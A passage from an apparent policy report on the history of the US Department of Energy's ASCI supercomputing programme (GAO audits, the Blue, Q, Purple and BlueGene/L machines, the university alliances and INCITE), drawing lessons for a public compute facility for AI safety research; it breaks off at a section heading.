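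The shortfall was worse on the physics test. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1999) reports that Blue Mountain reached 800 gigaFLOP/s on sPPM, the hydrodynamics program in the contract. This was half its Linpack speed, about a quarter of its peak, and less than the one teraFLOP/s originally required. By then SGI no longer had to meet that requirement, because Los Alamos had renegotiated the contract after SGI cancelled the processor. The new terms required only a "best effort" on sPPM.

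The Department of Energy nevertheless announced a world record for Blue Mountain based on its Linpack speed. GAO called this potentially misleading, since the original contract specified a much harder test, sPPM. The department replied that speed on sPPM varied greatly with the size of the problem, and that Linpack closely resembled parts of real weapons software. But according to GAO's record of a September 1998 meeting, programme officials had dismissed Linpack as a "toy program" that was no use for measuring what the weapons programme needed.

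Blue Mountain also broke down too often to pass all its acceptance tests on time. Outside reviewers had found in April 1998 that users could rarely get the whole machine. The department answered that the machine had only 1,024 processors then, and that by mid-1999 most of its time went to jobs using between 1,000 and 2,000 of its 6,144 processors. That was progress, but these jobs still used no more than a third of a computer that the laboratories had justified by the need for very large calculations. On Blue Pacific, a job that ran on 1,000 processors saved its results in 1,000 separate files, which scientists then had to manage.

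Flexible terms let the laboratories keep a supplier whose plans had changed and receive a large computer close to the original date. But they gave up the requirement that best represented their work, a physics test. Such a test constrains a supplier only if the buyer is willing to reject a machine that fails it, and Los Alamos had no replacement available.

### PathForward: paying for the missing parts

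ASCI needed a network fast enough to make thousands of processors work as one machine, and computers built for ordinary customers did not have one. ASCI paid for this separately through PathForward, a set of development contracts. Under these contracts, also known as non-recurring engineering, the buyer pays a supplier to work on technology that does not yet exist, instead of paying for a finished computer.

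President Clinton announced the first contracts in February 1998 at Los Alamos, where he also promised 100 teraFLOP/s by 2004. The contracts, worth $50 million over four years, went to Digital Equipment, IBM, Sun Microsystems and SGI/Cray, according to the department's press release, *President Clinton Announces DOE Partnership with Computer Companies*. Nextgov's *Four vendors win DOE research pacts* (1998) reports that all four would work on communication inside the computer. Tech Monitor reported $11 million for Digital and $5 million for SGI, which leaves about $34 million for IBM and Sun. Tech Monitor later reported that IBM used its share to develop faster switches for a 100-teraFLOP/s machine and expected to show prototypes in 2001.

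These sums were small compared with the two Blue contracts. Dividing the money among four companies spread the risk, and a company could put a successful network into its own products. It also meant that ASCI paid for several solutions to the same problem, knowing that it might use only one or two.

An early result came from Compaq, which had bought Digital. It connected 128 two-processor servers at Sandia and reached 154 gigaFLOP/s. A news report carried by Linux Today called this "well short" of ASCI's goals of 30 and 100 teraFLOP/s. That comparison was a little unfair, because Compaq was testing a network on 256 processors, while PathForward was meant to connect many thousands. Each processor delivered a promising 600 megaFLOP/s or so, roughly four times as much as one of Red's had on Linpack. Even so, a 30-teraFLOP/s machine would have needed about 50,000 of these processors, assuming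 the network lost no efficiency as it grew, and the test did not show how to connect that many.

### The 1998 audit: idle processors

While SGI and IBM were still building the Blue machines, GAO examined how the Department of Energy used the supercomputers it already had. The chairman of the House Budget Committee had asked for the review, which covered seven laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories. They had 42 supercomputers and about 17% of the world's supercomputing capacity. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1999), later testimony to Congress, put the cost of buying and running supercomputers from 1994 to 1997 at about $826 million.

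The auditors measured use in processor-hours. A computer with 256 processors has 184,320 processor-hours in a 30-day month (256 × 30 × 24). The auditors subtracted the hours when a machine was down for repairs or maintenance, then calculated what percentage of the remainder went to users' programs. The laboratories supplied data for 35 computers. For those with more than 128 processors, the auditors also asked how many jobs ran on up to a quarter of the machine, up to half, up to three-quarters, or more.

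| Laboratory | Average use, fiscal 1997 | Unused capacity (gigaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley | 75% | 129 |
| Oak Ridge | 69% | 65 |
| Argonne | 63% | 17 |
| Sandia | 57% | 896 |
| Livermore | 51% | 173 |
| Los Alamos | 39% | 464 |
| Pacific Northwest | 31% | 143 |
| All seven | 59% | 1,685 |

On the largest machines, fewer than 5% of jobs used more than half of the processors, and on Red the share was below 1%. GAO concluded that the laboratories were mostly running small calculations on computers bought for huge ones.

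The department objected that counting jobs was misleading, because a few large jobs can take up most of a computer's time. It said the largest jobs accounted for 80% of all use on Red. GAO accepted the figure but pointed out that Red was busy for only 43% of its available time. The largest jobs therefore took about 34% of the available time (80% of 43%), and 57% was unused. The department also argued that a parallel computer can run out of memory or network capacity long before every processor is busy, so it might be full at well under 70% processor use. GAO agreed that processor-hours were an imperfect measure, but nobody it spoke to could offer a better one, and Berkeley was reaching 75% with similar commercial technology.

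Counting jobs does understate the importance of large ones, and a capability machine will always have some idle processors while it frees enough of them for the next big calculation. More than half of the unused capacity was at Sandia, where Red had entered service less than four months before the end of the fiscal year and programmers were still writing the software to use it. But the department could not show that these reasons explained the whole gap. In September 1995 it had stopped requiring laboratories to report use, to reduce paperwork, and it did not consider such figures when deciding whether to buy another computer.

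Managers of a public machine for AI safety research would face the same question from auditors. If they bought it for a few very large training runs, a count of jobs would make it look underused. They would do better to agree at the start how much of its time should go to large jobs and how much idle time that justifies, and then publish the figures.

### Missed chances to share

GAO's second complaint was that laboratories bought new computers without checking whether another laboratory had spare capacity. Berkeley, whose centre served about 2,000 researchers around the country, was the exception. In February 1998 Livermore paid $4.5 million to lease about 200 gigaFLOP/s for a year from a centre in Pittsburgh, for universities working with ASCI. The department's laboratories had more than eight times that capacity idle. Officials said they had first looked informally for spare capacity,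 but they had no record of the search. GAO acknowledged that Livermore may have leased the capacity partly because the universities had foreign researchers, whose access to the laboratories' machines was unresolved.

Los Alamos was installing Blue Mountain in the same room as Nirvana Blue, a $40 million machine of similar design for the department's civilian research office. Officials at first talked about joining the two to reach 4 teraFLOP/s, but they had no formal agreement to do so. The head of ASCI told the auditors that he would like the other office to drop "Blue" from its machine's name.

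The department said secrecy made ASCI's computers very difficult to share. GAO replied that the designers had planned for sharing. Operators had to be able to switch Red between secret and open work in less than 30 minutes, and ASCI had promised outside users 10% of its machines. This was a good answer for open research but a weaker one for secret work between laboratories, because GAO's main example of successful sharing was Berkeley, a civilian centre. A year later, GAO itself reported that the department had bought the second Blue machine because the technology for secure long-distance computing was not ready.

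The auditors' criticism of oversight was better supported. No person or office in the department knew how many supercomputers the department had, what they cost or how much people used them. Los Alamos was to receive $38 million for Blue Mountain in fiscal 1999, but budget documents showed only $2.8 million of it. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 required agencies to compare and justify their information technology purchases. The department's research offices regarded supercomputers as scientific tools and reviewed their own purchases, so the office that wanted a machine also decided whether the department needed it.

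### The 1999 audit: plans without definitions

A year later GAO reviewed ASCI itself at the request of a House subcommittee on military procurement. Between July 1998 and June 1999 its auditors read the programme's plans and budgets, visited the three laboratories, interviewed managers and attended two of the meetings where researchers reported progress. They found that suppliers had met most of the contract dates for delivering hardware, but could not tell whether the rest of the programme was on schedule.

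ASCI's main plan dated from 1996, and managers had changed the software milestones many times since without issuing a new plan. Documents listed different milestones or gave different dates for the same one. Most milestones had no definition of success. For example, a milestone on "micro-aging" was due in 1997. Los Alamos officials had not heard of it and thought it was Sandia's. Sandia officials agreed that it was theirs and believed they had met it, but could not say exactly what it had required. In another case, Sandia reported that it had met most of the 1998 milestones for an important software project, even though the project was six months late. The reports were accurate, but some of the essential tasks had no milestones.

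Planning was better for one milestone, the first three-dimensional simulation of a weapon's primary, due at the end of 1999. Reviewers had written down technical specifications in advance and checked the progress of Los Alamos and Livermore.

The auditors had similar trouble tracking ASCI's costs. In 1995 the department estimated that the program would cost $1.7 billion for fiscal years 1996 to 2001, and by 1999 the estimate had risen to $2.9 billion. Officials attributed the increase to President Clinton's decision in August 1995 to seek a treaty banning even the smallest nuclear explosions, which made the country far more dependent on simulation. That decision may not explain the whole increase, since Livermore's scientists had already calculated in 1994 that the work would need more than 100 teraFLOP/s. Officials also admitted that they had underestimated the equipment needed to turn results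 into images. Headquarters tracked each laboratory's spending only in broad categories, so it could not tell which projects were over budget. One laboratory manager told the auditors that his laboratory tracked the technical progress of projects but not their costs.

In Reis's reply, the department blamed many of the conflicting dates on a printing error that had shifted the labels on a chart. It said the Sandia project was not late, because managers had reset the schedule at the start of fiscal 1998. GAO answered that moving the schedule did not remove the delay, and that other Sandia projects had to change their plans while they waited. The department also argued that researchers need room to change course, so managers should control spending at a higher level than the individual project.

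Its best evidence came from a panel of outside and laboratory experts under Venkatesh Narayanamurti, Harvard's dean of engineering. In March 1999 the panel had called the hardware programme "a world class effort" and praised ASCI's management. These findings are largely compatible with the audit, because the experts judged whether the work was good, while GAO asked whether someone outside the programme could check that it was on time and within budget. ASCI's work was probably good, but its progress and spending were hard for outsiders to check.

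### What the department changed

GAO made five recommendations in the two reports, and the department fully carried out one. In 1999 the department agreed to set up a proper system for planning and tracking. According to GAO, it later defined success for every critical milestone, wrote annual plans and reported progress every quarter. But the department refused to track the cost of individual projects.

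GAO twice recommended that the department make ASCI a "strategic system", a category for its most expensive and urgent projects, which were reviewed at the highest level. ASCI met every criterion, including a cost above $400 million. The department refused both times, arguing that ASCI was a programme and not a physical asset, and that senior officials already supervised it.

The remaining recommendation, from 1998, was that the department set up an independent process to justify new supercomputers, which would include checking how much laboratories used their existing ones and whether they could share. The department created separate reviews for administrative and scientific computers, and left the review of scientific computers to the offices that bought them. GAO called this "not fully responsive", although it lists all five recommendations as "Closed – Implemented" on its website.

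## ASCI White to BlueGene/L: delays, clusters and a new design

ASCI's suppliers had met most of their delivery dates by 1999, as GAO acknowledged in its second audit. The later machines had a more mixed record. The table compares what ASCI expected of each computer with what arrived. Speeds are peak teraFLOP/s, except for Red, which had a Linpack target. Most of the delivered speeds come from Larzelere's list. The promises come from contracts and announcements of the time or, where those are missing, from ASCI's plans. A dash marks a missing price.

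| Machine | Laboratory, supplier | Price ($ million) | Speed promised | Speed delivered | Date promised | Date delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Sandia, Intel | 46–55 | 1 | 1.3 | End of 1996 | December 1996, complete in June 1997 |
| Blue Pacific | Livermore, IBM | 93–95 | 3 | 3.8 | 1998 | Early 1999 |
| Blue Mountain | Los Alamos, SGI | 110–135 | 3 | 3.1 | December 1998 | Early 1999 |
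| White | Livermore, IBM | — | 10 | 12.2 | 2000 | September 2000 |
| Q | Los Alamos, Compaq | 200–215 | 30 | 20.5 | Mid-2002 | November 2002, in two halves |
| Red Storm | Sandia, Cray | — | 40 | 43.5 | 2004 | 2005 |
| Purple | Livermore, IBM | 290, with BlueGene/L | 100 | 92.8 | Fiscal 2005 | Dedicated October 2005 |
| BlueGene/L | Livermore, IBM | 290, with Purple | 360 | 367 | Fiscal 2005 | Dedicated October 2005 |

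The lower price for Blue Mountain is the $110 million contract that Nextgov reported in 1996, and the higher one is GAO's figure from two years later. A teraFLOP/s of peak speed cost about $30 million on Red, $10 million on Q, and $630,000 on Purple and BlueGene/L combined.

White was a larger successor to Blue Pacific, with 8,192 processors and a faster network that IBM had developed under PathForward. It became the world's fastest computer in November 2000. By March 2001 the three laboratories could use it remotely, through a system they had lacked when they bought the two Blues. But White was too slow for the hardest weapons calculations. Los Alamos and Livermore had each simulated a complete weapon's explosion in three dimensions by May 2002, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *High-Performance Computing for National Security* (2002). The run took nearly 3,000 hours on one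 of the world's fastest computers. The 100-teraFLOP/s target came from a 1994 calculation based on the assumption that an analyst could wait 100 hours.

### ASCI Q: two-thirds of the promised speed

Los Alamos was to have the next machine, Q. The laboratories and the department took 21 months to choose Compaq. In August 2000, *Compaq to build 30-TFLOPS supercomputer for Energy* (Orr, 2000) reported a $200 million contract for a computer of more than 30 teraFLOP/s by mid-2002. In May 2002 Los Alamos still expected 30 teraFLOP/s and gave the price as $215 million, most of which depended on Q meeting technical milestones.

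Eleven months later the planned total was 20.48 teraFLOP/s. John Morrison, who ran computing at Los Alamos, gave this figure in *The ASCI Q System at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2003) without explaining the change. Hewlett-Packard had taken over Compaq in the meantime, but none of these accounts links the takeover to the smaller machine or states whether the price also fell. If Los Alamos paid the full $215 million, each teraFLOP/s cost about $10.5 million instead of $7 million.

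Staged delivery made the setback less harmful. Scientists began secret work on the first half of Q in August 2002 and finished an important weapons calculation in about 78 days. Morrison estimated that the same calculation would have taken more than 430 days on Blue Mountain. While engineers were still testing the second half, before connecting it to the secure network, other scientists used it for open research. They simulated the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, and ran the first million-atom simulation in biology. These runs gave the engineers a realistic workload to test with, and used more than 4.3 million processor-hours. About half of that time went to jobs on 1,024 processors, a quarter of the processors in that half of the machine, and only a tenth went to larger jobs.

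### Half the speed was missing

Q had another problem, which its users had not noticed. *The Case of the Missing Supercomputer Performance* (Petrini, Kerbyson and Pakin, 2003) reports that they were delighted with how much faster their programs ran than on older machines. The three Los Alamos researchers had a mathematical model that predicted the speed of SAGE, a hydrodynamics program, from the speed of one processor and of the network. Its predictions were typically within 10% on other large computers, including ASCI's others. On 4,096 of Q's processors, each step of SAGE took twice as long as predicted.

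Either the model was wrong or something was wrong with the machine. Q had 2,048 nodes, which were small computers with four processors each. SAGE ran about as fast as predicted when it used one, two or three processors per node, and slowed down only when it used all four. Much of the lost time was spent on an operation in which all the processors combine their results and wait for the answer. The researchers made this operation seven times faster, which should have sped up SAGE by 78%, but SAGE barely improved, so they ruled out the network as the cause.

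They suspected that the operating system was interrupting SAGE to run its own housekeeping tasks. If a node had a spare processor, the tasks could run there, but if SAGE was using all four, the operating system had to interrupt SAGE on one of them. Yet when they tested every processor, interruptions took up at most 2.5% of each one's time, which seemed far too little to halve the speed.

The interruptions did so much damage because they came at different times on different processors. Programs like SAGE calculate for a few milliseconds and then exchange results, and no processor can continue until the slowest has finished. With thousands of processors, at least one was nearly always late, and all the others waited for it. In an extreme example from Petrini and colleagues, a program exchanges results every millisecond, and one of its 4,096 processors is delayed by 100 milliseconds each time,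 so the whole program runs about 100 times slower.

When the researchers added up the delays on each node, they found that the three nodes that did management work in each group of 32 had extra interruptions, some lasting a third of a second. Every node also had shorter interruptions, which did more harm than the long ones to programs that exchange results often. In January 2003 the researchers removed about ten background programs from every node, ran another half as often, and moved several more onto a single node in each group. They also kept SAGE off two of the management nodes. SAGE divides the simulated material into small pieces called cells, and the table shows how many cells Q could update each second after these changes.

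| How SAGE ran | Processors | Million cells per second |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes (estimated from half of Q) | 8,192 | 69 |
| On three processors in each node | 6,144 | 129 |
| After the changes, average | 7,680 | 121 |
| After the changes, best result | 7,680 | 153 |
| Model's prediction | 8,192 | 178 |

The changes raised SAGE's average speed by 75% without new hardware. Leaving a quarter of the processors idle worked about as well. Linpack would not have exposed the fault, because processors running it seldom have to wait for one another, and Q had reached a respectable 68% of its peak on that test. Chips that train a large AI model have to wait for one another as SAGE's processors did, so a public AI machine would need staff who can work out how fast it should run.

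### Linux clusters for smaller jobs

Weapons scientists also had thousands of small jobs, for which machines like White and Q were needlessly expensive. Programmers wrote code during the day and tested it overnight on many different problems. Analysts repeated a simulation with slightly different inputs to see how much the result changed. The laboratories found a cheaper way to run these small jobs, known as capacity work.

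In 1994 the researchers Donald Becker and Thomas Sterling had linked 16 ordinary PC processors through a standard office network. They used Linux, a free operating system whose code anyone can change. Nobody knew whether such a cluster could reach several teraFLOP/s. Livermore began studying the gaps in the technology in late 1999, retrained some of its staff to build clusters, and tried two small ones before ordering a large one in 2002.

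The large one, the Multiprogrammatic Capability Resource (MCR), consisted of 1,152 PCs with two Intel processors each. Its peak speed was 11.2 teraFLOP/s, slightly below White's, but it was faster on Linpack, at 7.6 teraFLOP/s compared with White's 7.3. Livermore paid for it with money from its other research programmes, whose scientists wanted computers like ASCI's but had no budget for them. ASCI then bought similar clusters for weapons work at Livermore and Los Alamos. Sandia had been building its own cluster, CPlant, from Compaq workstations since the late 1990s, and in 2005 it bought Thunderbird, a 64-teraFLOP/s cluster, from Dell.

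The laboratories did not publish the final prices. Larzelere guesses from press releases that each cluster cost "somewhere in the low tens of millions". If that means $10 million to $30 million, then very roughly, MCR cost $1 million to $3 million per teraFLOP/s and Thunderbird less than $500,000 per teraFLOP/s, compared with about $10 million for Q. Comparing peak speeds favors the clusters, because data moved more slowly between their processors and memory and across their networks. The clusters also benefited from earlier spending. PathForward had helped fund MCR's network and file-management software, and MCR's price does not include that money.

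Mark Seager, who led Livermore's computer purchases, concluded that one-off machines were probably a poor way to meet demand for capacity, because a laboratory gets better at building systems by building similar ones repeatedly. A public AI programme could likewise run its short tests on standard machines and keep its expensive machine for training.

### Purple and BlueGene/L: one contract, two designs

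Clusters did not solve the problem of the largest jobs, and the machines built for them were getting very big. Q covered 1,266 square metres, more than eight times Red's floor area, and used 2.5 megawatts to provide a fifth of ASCI's target speed. Japan's Earth Simulator, which became the world's fastest computer in 2002, used 10 megawatts for 40 teraFLOP/s and reportedly cost $350 million.

Paul Messina, who succeeded Gil Weigand as head of ASCI, set up a small programme to explore designs that the market would not produce by itself. In 2000 Seager and his colleague David Nowak visited an IBM research centre to look at networks. A researcher there described a computer he was designing for physicists at Columbia University. None of its parts was especially fast, but it would get its speed from an enormous number of small, low-power processors. Seager decided that ASCI should be interested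 in the whole machine.

The other two laboratories and headquarters had good reasons to doubt it. Nobody had programmed more than a few thousand processors at once, and this design needed tens of thousands. ASCI asked six outside computer scientists to review the idea in early 2001. They strongly supported further research, but advised ASCI to aim for early working programs rather than an early full-size machine. In November 2001 Livermore signed a development contract with IBM that did not commit the laboratory to buying the computer.

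The laboratories asked for bids for Purple, the 100-teraFLOP/s machine, in April 2002. They required a balance between its parts so that fast processors would not have to wait for data. For example, Purple needed at least half a byte of memory for every FLOP/s. The request also let companies propose unusual designs as an option, and IBM offered a full-size version of its experimental computer, BlueGene/L. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002) reported in November that IBM would build both machines for $290 million.

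| As announced in 2002 | Purple | BlueGene/L |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | 100 | 360 |
| Processors | 12,544 | About 130,000 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 50 | 16 |
| Memory per FLOP/s (bytes) | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Disk storage (terabytes) | 2,000 | 400 |
| Main use | Simulating whole weapons | Selected scientific problems |

Most of these figures come from Route Fifty's *Energy announces $290 million supercomputer pact* (2002). BlueGene/L had less than a tenth of the memory per FLOP/s that the laboratories required, so it could not have won the contract by itself. Scientists would use it as a second machine for problems that divide easily among many processors, such as the strength of materials or the deterioration of explosives, and put what they learned into the weapons programs that ran on Purple.

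Buying both Purple and BlueGene/L meant that the laboratories could still do their most important work if BlueGene/L failed. Purple had the same basic design as Blue Pacific and White, and the existing weapons programs moved to it easily. If ASCI had bought only Purple, it would have reached its target but had no cheaper way to go further. However, both machines came from IBM, so ASCI lacked the protection against trouble at a supplier that it had gained by buying the two Blues from different companies.

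Budget cuts in 2003 nearly prevented ASCI from buying both. Livermore saved money by accepting a Linux cluster instead of the more expensive early system IBM had proposed, and it used MCR's success as a bargaining point. It also persuaded IBM to make a cheaper node for Purple and declined to buy one of the company's software products.

In 2004, a quarter of BlueGene/L reached 70.7 teraFLOP/s on Linpack, making it the world's fastest computer. The complete machine reached 280.6 teraFLOP/s a year later. Livermore and IBM scientists used it to simulate more than 500 million atoms of molten tantalum solidifying, at over 100 teraFLOP/s for seven hours without a break. This was strong evidence against the fear that so many processors could not work together, although this kind of problem suited the machine.

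The original request called for the full Purple machine in October 2004, but IBM shipped it the following summer. Larzelere writes that it delivered the 100 teraFLOP/s IBM had designed it for, but his list of machines gives 92.8. It had 12,288 processors instead of the 12,544 that IBM (2002) had announced, and each was about 5% slower than the announcement implied. The difference hardly mattered to the scientists, but ASCI had presented 100 teraFLOP/s as its goal for ten years, and the experimental BlueGene/L passed that mark instead of Purple.

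### How Livermore and IBM worked together

Livermore bought five large ASCI systems from IBM between 1996 and 2005, and the two developed a routine, which Seager summarised on a slide that ASCI used for years. Research produced ideas for a new design, outside experts reviewed them, and the best were tested under a development contract. Livermore then bought the machine under a flexible contract with targets and regular reviews, and experience with the finished machine informed the next round of research.

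The contracts allowed for things going wrong. A clause that began as an understanding over Blue Pacific required IBM to make "reasonable efforts" to meet the specification and schedule. If it could not, both sides had to negotiate changes to the work and, if necessary, the price. The Purple contract also let either side leave without heavy penalties if those talks failed. Seager recalled that this arrangement let the two sides deal with serious problems as they arose.

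Livermore combined this flexibility with close supervision. Every known risk had a plan, a decision deadline and a named person responsible. Staff at different levels of the two organisations checked progress weekly, monthly and quarterly, and Seager said these checks revealed problems early enough to keep to the schedule. Some Livermore engineers spent time at IBM's plant in New York State, so they knew whom to call when a part failed. Programmers attended workshops on BlueGene/L and practised on a simulator long before the machine arrived.

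Larzelere's evidence that all this worked comes mainly from Seager and an IBM executive, who both had reason to think well of it. Los Alamos had also renegotiated with SGI over Blue Mountain, and gave up its most important performance test. With Q it took a stricter approach, tying most of the payment to results, and still received a machine a third slower than planned. IBM came closer to its promises than either of Los Alamos's suppliers, but it was a stronger company and had experience with the same basic design. A public AI programme could copy the clause and the supervision more easily than the relationship with the supplier, since a chip maker with much larger private customers has less to gain from being patient.

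### Did ASCI need machines this large?

In 2003 the Senate committee that controlled the department's budget ordered two studies of what the work required and which kinds of computer would suit it. JASON carried out the one on nuclear weapons. The other, the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed*, covered supercomputing as a whole, and the department's civilian science office joined it. *Getting Up to Speed* recommended that the agencies that depend on supercomputers take the main responsibility for advancing them and for keeping several strong American suppliers.

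The JASON study by Schwitters and colleagues found that scientists wanted about twice as much computing as ASCI had. Five years earlier, GAO had found the laboratories' computers idle much of the time. Since then, programmers had learned to use parallel machines and the weapons programs had become ready to run. But scientists did not pay for their computer time, so a long queue did not prove that they needed it. JASON thought that real technical requirements justified the demand overall, but doubted part of it. Some simulations tested whether weapons would survive conditions that planners had imagined during the Cold War, and JASON advised the government to drop or postpone any that no longer justified their cost.

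JASON also examined what would happen if ASCI delayed Purple and Red Storm. It assumed a cut of $33 million, or 24%, in the 2004 budget for computers and roughly flat spending for several years afterwards. Postponing the largest jobs carried moderate risk. The greater danger was that total computing power would fall below a third of demand between 2005 and 2008, when the laboratories had to refurbish one major weapon and approve critical parts of another. Without timely simulations, managers might spend $50 million to $100 million on precautionary work that better information would have shown to be unnecessary. Stretching out the purchases would also waste money, because ASCI would buy chips after they had stopped being good value.

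JASON therefore supported the large machines, but its most urgent recommendation was to buy more capacity, which ASCI had already begun to do with its Linux clusters. JASON also warned that a machine of 1,000 teraFLOP/s might need 100,000 processors, and questioned whether programs and hardware would be reliable at that scale. BlueGene/L, then on order, went into service two years later with 131,072 processors.

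According to Larzelere, ASCI generally answered critics by arguing that nobody could learn to program a teraFLOP/s computer without having one. This argument was sound for the first machines, when the software did not exist, but it would justify buying almost any computer, so it could not show how large the later ones should be. Larzelere also writes that ASCI's managers adopted reviewers' recommendations unless these would distract the programme from its mission, which left the managers to decide what counted as a distraction.

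*Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, by McCoy, Clouse and Neely, describes Purple's three-dimensional simulation of a complete weapon as entry-level. Livermore did not demonstrate simulations detailed enough for routine design and assessment until about 2019, on a much faster machine. In late 2024, McCoy and colleagues expected these more detailed simulations to become standard practice in 2025. The 1994 target was high enough to start the work, but scientists needed about two more decades of new computers after Purple before they could rely on such simulations every day.

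## University researchers on government machines

Nearly everyone who ran those weapons simulations worked for a laboratory that owned the machines. Independent AI safety researchers would be more like the university scientists who used government supercomputers through two programmes. ASCI's academic alliances, which began in 1997, paid five universities to build large simulations and gave them time on its computers. INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) holds a yearly competition for time on the Department of Energy's largest machines for open science.

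### Why ASCI paid universities

Outside scientists could not check ASCI's secret work. Larzelere writes that the programme managers' solution was for universities to use similar methods on subjects that were not secret, so that other scientists could criticise the results in public.

Gil Weigand, who ran ASCI, also expected universities to help with problems that were too hard for the laboratories alone, and to train future weapons scientists. Finally, he wanted to "develop a broad consensus that simulation is an appropriate means" of keeping confidence in the weapons. ASCI was now paying some of the academics best placed to find reasons to distrust simulation, and it had an interest in what the universities found because it could not replace nuclear tests with simulation unless people trusted the method.

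### The five centres

ASCI announced the competition in November 1996, and more than 40 universities sent people to a meeting near Dallas the next month. To save applicants work, the organisers first asked for only about ten pages. Around 80 teams wrote these short proposals, and about half went on to submit full ones. Officials and laboratory scientists then visited the most promising universities. Dick Watson of Livermore, who helped run the competition, recalled that even universities rejected in the first round called it fair. The energy secretary announced the winners on 31 July 1997, and the first money followed in the autumn, according to *Introduction to the accelerated strategic computing initiative academic strategic alliance program*.

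Each university chose its own subject, but the subject had to be about as complex as a weapon and raise similar scientific problems. Chicago simulated thermonuclear explosions on stars, and Stanford simulated gas turbine engines. Illinois worked on solid-fuel rockets, Utah on explosives caught in fires, and Caltech on how explosives and other materials respond to shock waves. Caltech announced that the universities would not take part in research related to nuclear weapons. That was true of their subjects, although ASCI was paying for methods its weapons scientists could use. In *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?*, a longer version of a 1998 article, Paine and McKinzie (2014) included the alliances in their critique of the weapons programme.

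The American Institute of Physics reported in *DOE Announces Supercomputer Partnerships with Universities* that the alliances would cost $250 million over ten years, or about $5 million a year for each centre. The universities would also get about 10% of the time on the department's three most powerful computers, Red and the two Blues. A tenth of their combined peak speed was about 0.8 teraFLOP/s, or 160 gigaFLOP/s for each centre. This share was close to the Linpack speed of the world's top-ranked computer in late 1994, so the offer was generous, even though peak speeds overstate a machine's performance in practice. Larzelere confirms that the universities used ASCI's machines, but gives no figure for the time they received.

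The centres' funding was also secure. Each had a five-year contract, and in January 2003 the National Nuclear Security Administration (2003) renewed all five for another five years, at $22 million each. ASCI had also given 13 smaller university projects three-year grants, typically worth $200,000 to $400,000 a year. But when its budget tightened, it ended some of these grants in 2001 and the rest by late 2002.

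### Keeping secret and open work apart

The universities studied open subjects, so their programs and results contained no secrets, but someone might have reached classified data through a machine that also did weapons work. ASCI dealt with this in different ways: Red had disks that operators could disconnect, half of Q did open research before it joined the secure network, and Livermore leased a separate machine in Pittsburgh for its university partners.

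If a public AI machine held a company's model weights, deciding who may log in would be hard, because AI safety researchers work in many countries and the company might object to some of them. Leasing or buying a second machine for open work would cost more but avoid this dispute.

INCITE uses separate machines at the department's civilian laboratories. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) lists the information that users may not put on them, including classified material, data that could identify someone, and information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The last restriction could be a serious obstacle for AI safety researchers, who test, among other things, whether a model will help someone make such weapons. They would need either an exemption or a more secure machine.

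### What the centres produced

By 2005 all five centres had built the large simulations they had promised. An image from Chicago's program, FLASH, appeared on the cover of *Physics Today* in February 2002. It showed material building up on the surface of a star, igniting and starting a runaway thermonuclear reaction. All five universities also set up teaching programmes in computer simulation.

The work was harder to organise than the universities had expected. Professors and students could not write, test and maintain such large programs by themselves, so the centres had to hire full-time scientists and programmers. Physicists, engineers and computer scientists tended to go back to working on their own departments' problems. Every autumn a panel of seven, including five members from outside the national laboratories, reviewed each centre. Watson thought these reviews were crucial in keeping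 the disciplines working together. A public programme that offered AI researchers only machine time would leave them to find programmers themselves.

The alliances were also supposed to expose ASCI's methods to outside criticism, but there is less evidence that this worked. Larzelere's account gives no example of a university finding that led the laboratories to distrust or change a weapons simulation, though his history celebrates the programme and he may have left such cases out. The successor programme did put more emphasis on checking simulations and estimating how wrong their predictions could be, according to ASC's *University Partnerships*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Alliances* reports that this programme is still running and had nine centres in 2025.

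### INCITE: a competition for very large jobs

INCITE began with three projects, according to Berkeley Lab, and awarded computing time to 75 for 2026. Its main machines are Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne in Illinois. Frontier has a peak speed of about two million teraFLOP/s, or 20,000 times ASCI's original target.

Anyone in the world, including companies, may apply to INCITE. Applicants do not need to have the department's funding, work with its scientists or study anything related to its mission. Computer time is free for researchers who intend to publish, while those who want to keep their results private pay the full cost. But INCITE provides only computer time, storage and technical help, and applicants are ineligible unless they already have the money for staff and everything else.

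They also have to show that they need a very large machine. In most cases their main runs should use at least 20% of it, which on Frontier means nearly 8,000 GPUs. Researchers who run many separate jobs can qualify if the work would take unreasonably long on a smaller computer, but not if they have bundled small jobs to reach the threshold. The rule guards against small jobs like those GAO criticised on the weapons laboratories' largest computers.

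Under these rules, a safety researcher could apply to train a large model several times under different conditions, but one who wanted to run thousands of short tests on an existing model would probably have to go elsewhere. The program accepts AI projects, and the 2026 awards include a million node-hours on Aurora (a node-hour is one node used for one hour) for building AI models of materials. But the announcement (INCITE, 2025) describes ten projects, and none of them studies the safety of AI itself.

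The figures below, from Berrill and colleagues, are for 2026. Some projects received time on more than one machine. Polaris, a smaller computer at Argonne, is not available for 2027.

| | Frontier | Aurora | Polaris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node-hours requested (million) | 82 | 53 | 6.9 |
| Node-hours awarded (million) | 37 | 29.3 | 2.45 |
| Requested for each one awarded | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Projects | 50 | 37 | 15 |
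| Median award (node-hours) | 700,000 | 780,000 | 150,000 |

The median award on Frontier would occupy the whole machine for about three days. Each node has four GPUs, so the award comes to 2.8 million GPU-hours. A typical academic AI researcher has four GPUs and would have to run them for 80 years to get that much computing.

INCITE accepted 46% of new proposals for 2026. Competition used to be fiercer. Applicants for 2020 requested more than three times the available computing time, and INCITE (2024) states that only a quarter to a third of new proposals have historically succeeded. The arrival of Frontier and Aurora probably explains much of the change. Even so, reviewers judged 88% of the 2026 proposals worthy of support, so INCITE turned away about 50 proposals that reviewers thought it should support.

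### How INCITE chooses

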